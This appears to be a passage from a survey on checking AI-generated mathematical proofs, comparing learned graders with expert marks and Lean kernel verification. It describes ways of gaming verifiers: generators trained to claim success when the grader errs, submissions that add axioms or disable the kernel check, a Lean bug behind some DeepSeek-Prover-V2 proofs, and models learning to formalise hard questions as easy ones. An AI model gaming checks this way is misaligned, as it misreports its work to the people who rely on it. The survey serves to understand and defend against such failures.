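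Suppose the proof is wrong and $m=1$. If the grader correctly scores the proof 0, a self-assessment that admits the failure earns a reward of 0.24 and one that claims success earns 0. If the grader wrongly scores the proof 1, claiming success earns 1 and admitting the failure earns 0.76. The generator therefore learns to predict the grader's score, which encourages honesty only when the grader is right.

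In the final system, one model wrote and graded the proofs. For each competition problem, it started with 64 candidate proofs, wrote 64 reports checking each, and revised the best until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

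These results show that a learned grader can guide a generator to excellent proofs. They are much weaker evidence about false acceptance, because only four of the 24 problems ended without a complete solution. Even if the grader had rejected all four attempts, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate would be 53%. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs, which favours DeepSeek's generator because it was trained against that grader.

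### Learned graders against expert marks

Larger tests give more precise error rates. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three inexpensive open models with human graders on 1,000 proofs of IMO-style problems. The judges saw a reference solution, and a proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. Human graders passed 34.1% of the proofs. The false acceptance rates below follow from that pass rate and Grayzel's reported precision and recall.

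| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 10% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 18% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 28% | 36.0% |
| Majority of the three | 91% | 16% | 25.6% |
| All three must accept | 78% | 7% | 14.5% |

If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept only about 0.5% of wrong proofs. The measured rate is 14 times as high. More expensive models might not do much better. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human verdicts no more often than the two better open models. Some of the "wrong" proofs are nearly right, since a proof that deserves 5 out of 7 counts as wrong.

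Some judges are far more lenient. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to mark five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, but Llama 4 Maverick, one of seven judges, passed 90.2%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of those they failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was also too generous, by an average of up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

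There is less evidence for research-level proofs. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from recent research papers. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a language-model judge had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs.

### Filtering answers to open problems

Open problems have no reference solution, and most attempts fail. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their agent, Aletheia, writes, checks and revises proofs in English. Its verifier passed 212 answers, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

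- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 (25%) were correct proofs that did not answer the intended question.
- 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended question.

The verifier rejected the other 488 answers. If all of those were wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%, and the true rate is higher if some were right. The 22% is within the range of Grayzel's individual judges, but a much smaller share of the accepted answers was correct. The formula for the accuracy of accepted answers predicts this when right answers are rare. The filter still saved the mathematicians from reading 488 answers.

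The 50 correct but unintended proofs resulted from specification errors. Aletheia often used the wrong meaning of a technical term because it had not seen the database's conventions. In other cases, the listed problem lacked a condition, sometimes because Erdős had left it out. A verifier that checks each step perfectly would accept all 50. Nine of the 13 problems solved as intended already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues say that searching for such solutions was harder than checking the proofs.

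The experts did not always agree on what counts as correct. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, but the fifth objected to a step that cited "standard comparison theorems" without details. They discussed it and still disagreed, so the paper uses a different proof.

In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran a similar system on about 3,800 open problems that language models had extracted from research papers. It marked 485 answers as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 of these solve the problem. They checked four of the results carefully, and the source papers' authors confirmed them, but the estimate for the rest relies partly on language-model judgements. The failures included invalid arguments, missing assumptions and proofs of weaker claims. The system also keeps shared notes between rounds, so if the verifier accepts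 a wrong lemma into them, later rounds may build on it with increasing confidence.

### What the Lean kernel guarantees

Lean is a widely used proof assistant. A complete Lean proof records every inference, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that each one follows from Lean's rules, its axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person, a language model or a search program found the proof. If a formal statement does not follow from the axioms, no prover can write a proof of it that a correctly working kernel accepts. This is worst-case soundness with zero error, and it needs no randomness.

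The software around the kernel also has to work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without an ordinary kernel check. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed at least three proofs that relied on the bug. A dishonest submitter could also add the desired result as an axiom, change a definition, or switch off the kernel check.

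*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against such tricks with Comparator, a checking program from Lean's developers. Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do. It then requires the statement and all the definitions behind it to match exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The user must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

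The benchmark has 68 open conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two within a budget of $300 per conjecture, and five in total after further attempts. Its 172 complete attempts on 56 of the others all failed. If each had ended in a wrong written proof, a grader with a 7% false acceptance rate would have passed about 12 of those proofs. When the kernel checks the proofs, extra attempts cost money but do not make a false acceptance more likely.

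The exact checker gives up some completeness in return. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, especially if the argument uses published results that a written proof could cite but that nobody has yet written in Lean.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel checks the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the question someone meant to ask. Small details of Lean can change a statement's meaning. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero. The claim that some number $x$ satisfies $1/x=0$ is false in ordinary mathematics, but it has a one-line proof in Lean, using $x=0$. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero, so $2-3=0$ and the identity $(n-3)+3=n$ fails for $n=2$.

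Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. The counts should not be read as error rates, because many variants repeat the same problems and 199 of the proven faults are unsound axioms in a single benchmark.

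One faulty statement concerned the smallest period $N$ of a sequence. It included the assumption that no number below $N$ was a period, but the formal definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics. Similarly, Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for Erdős problem 124, an open problem, because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

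Faults can also make a statement unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 such statements and corrected them. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. These faults lower a prover's score, while weakened statements raise it, so an overall score may hide both kinds of fault.

Language models can help find these faults, but they reintroduce the errors of a learned verifier. On a set of 92 problems chosen for known faults, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were right. Given its overall accuracy of 54.6%, it must have raised a false alarm in about half of the cases without a fault. It also accepted the faulty statements in the 9% it missed, and an exact proof check afterwards cannot correct those errors.

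Automatic formalisation has a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. If the kernel worked correctly, the other 15.5% must come mainly from statements that did not match the question or from errors in the reference answers.

Exact tools can also help check a translation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a language model instructions for auditing Lean versions of published theorems, which suggest proving or disproving special cases. If a special case with a known answer comes out wrong, the statement or one of its definitions is faulty. Passing these tests does not prove that the translation is faithful.

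Sometimes a problem has no single intended statement for the formal version to match. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof by Aristotle for a problem whose vague wording on the website left its intended meaning unclear. For another problem, about the density of certain sets of numbers, Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under a second, and that the claim remains open under a third. Such results can all be correct in Lean, but a mathematician has to decide which one answers the question.

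### AI proofs with machine-checked versions

By late 2026, AI developers were publishing major results with Lean proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced its Astra model's results on ten open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Each result came with a Lean certificate, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom published GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the five Erdős problems. One disproves Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets of $n$ positive integers in which every subset has a different sum. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed positive multiple of $2^n$. Astra proved that no such multiple exists. The Lean proof establishes this even though mathematicians have only begun to study the argument.

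A certificate covers only the formal statement that the kernel checked. Astra's disproof of problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, formally establishes only that a slowly growing function with a certain property exists. The argument also seems to give the function's approximate size, but the kernel has not checked this stronger claim.

A machine-checked proof can also settle doubts about a theorem when graders cannot. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that formalised a later paper on problem 1051, the problem that had divided Feng and colleagues' experts. The Lean version, which contains 111 lemmas and theorems, confirms the result but does not show that the disputed first proof gave enough detail.

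### Where learned errors can enter

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that language-model screening, expert review and kernel checking support different claims. A learned model's errors can have different effects depending on where the model is used in the process.

| Arrangement | What the learned model does | What its errors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Grader as a training reward | Scores the proof | Teach the generator to write faulty proofs that pass |
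| Grader before expert review | Chooses which proofs experts read | Waste experts' time or discard correct proofs |
| Automatic formalisation, then Lean | Translates the question and searches for a proof | Produce a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Statement reviewed by an expert, then Lean | Searches for a proof | Leave the problem unsolved |

Automatic formalisation becomes riskier if training rewards the model for every statement it proves. The model could then learn to translate hard questions into easy statements, and the kernel would accept each proof. Fixing the statement before the prover starts, as Adamczewski and Bloom do, prevents this, although the prover can still exploit a fault already in the statement.

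Reviewing a formal statement also makes better use of experts' time than reviewing written proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast their benchmark with First Proof, a project in which 30 referees reviewed 39 written proofs, two or three to a proof. The referees could judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but every new AI system requires another round of reviews. A formal statement needs careful review only once, after which the kernel can check any number of attempts by any prover.
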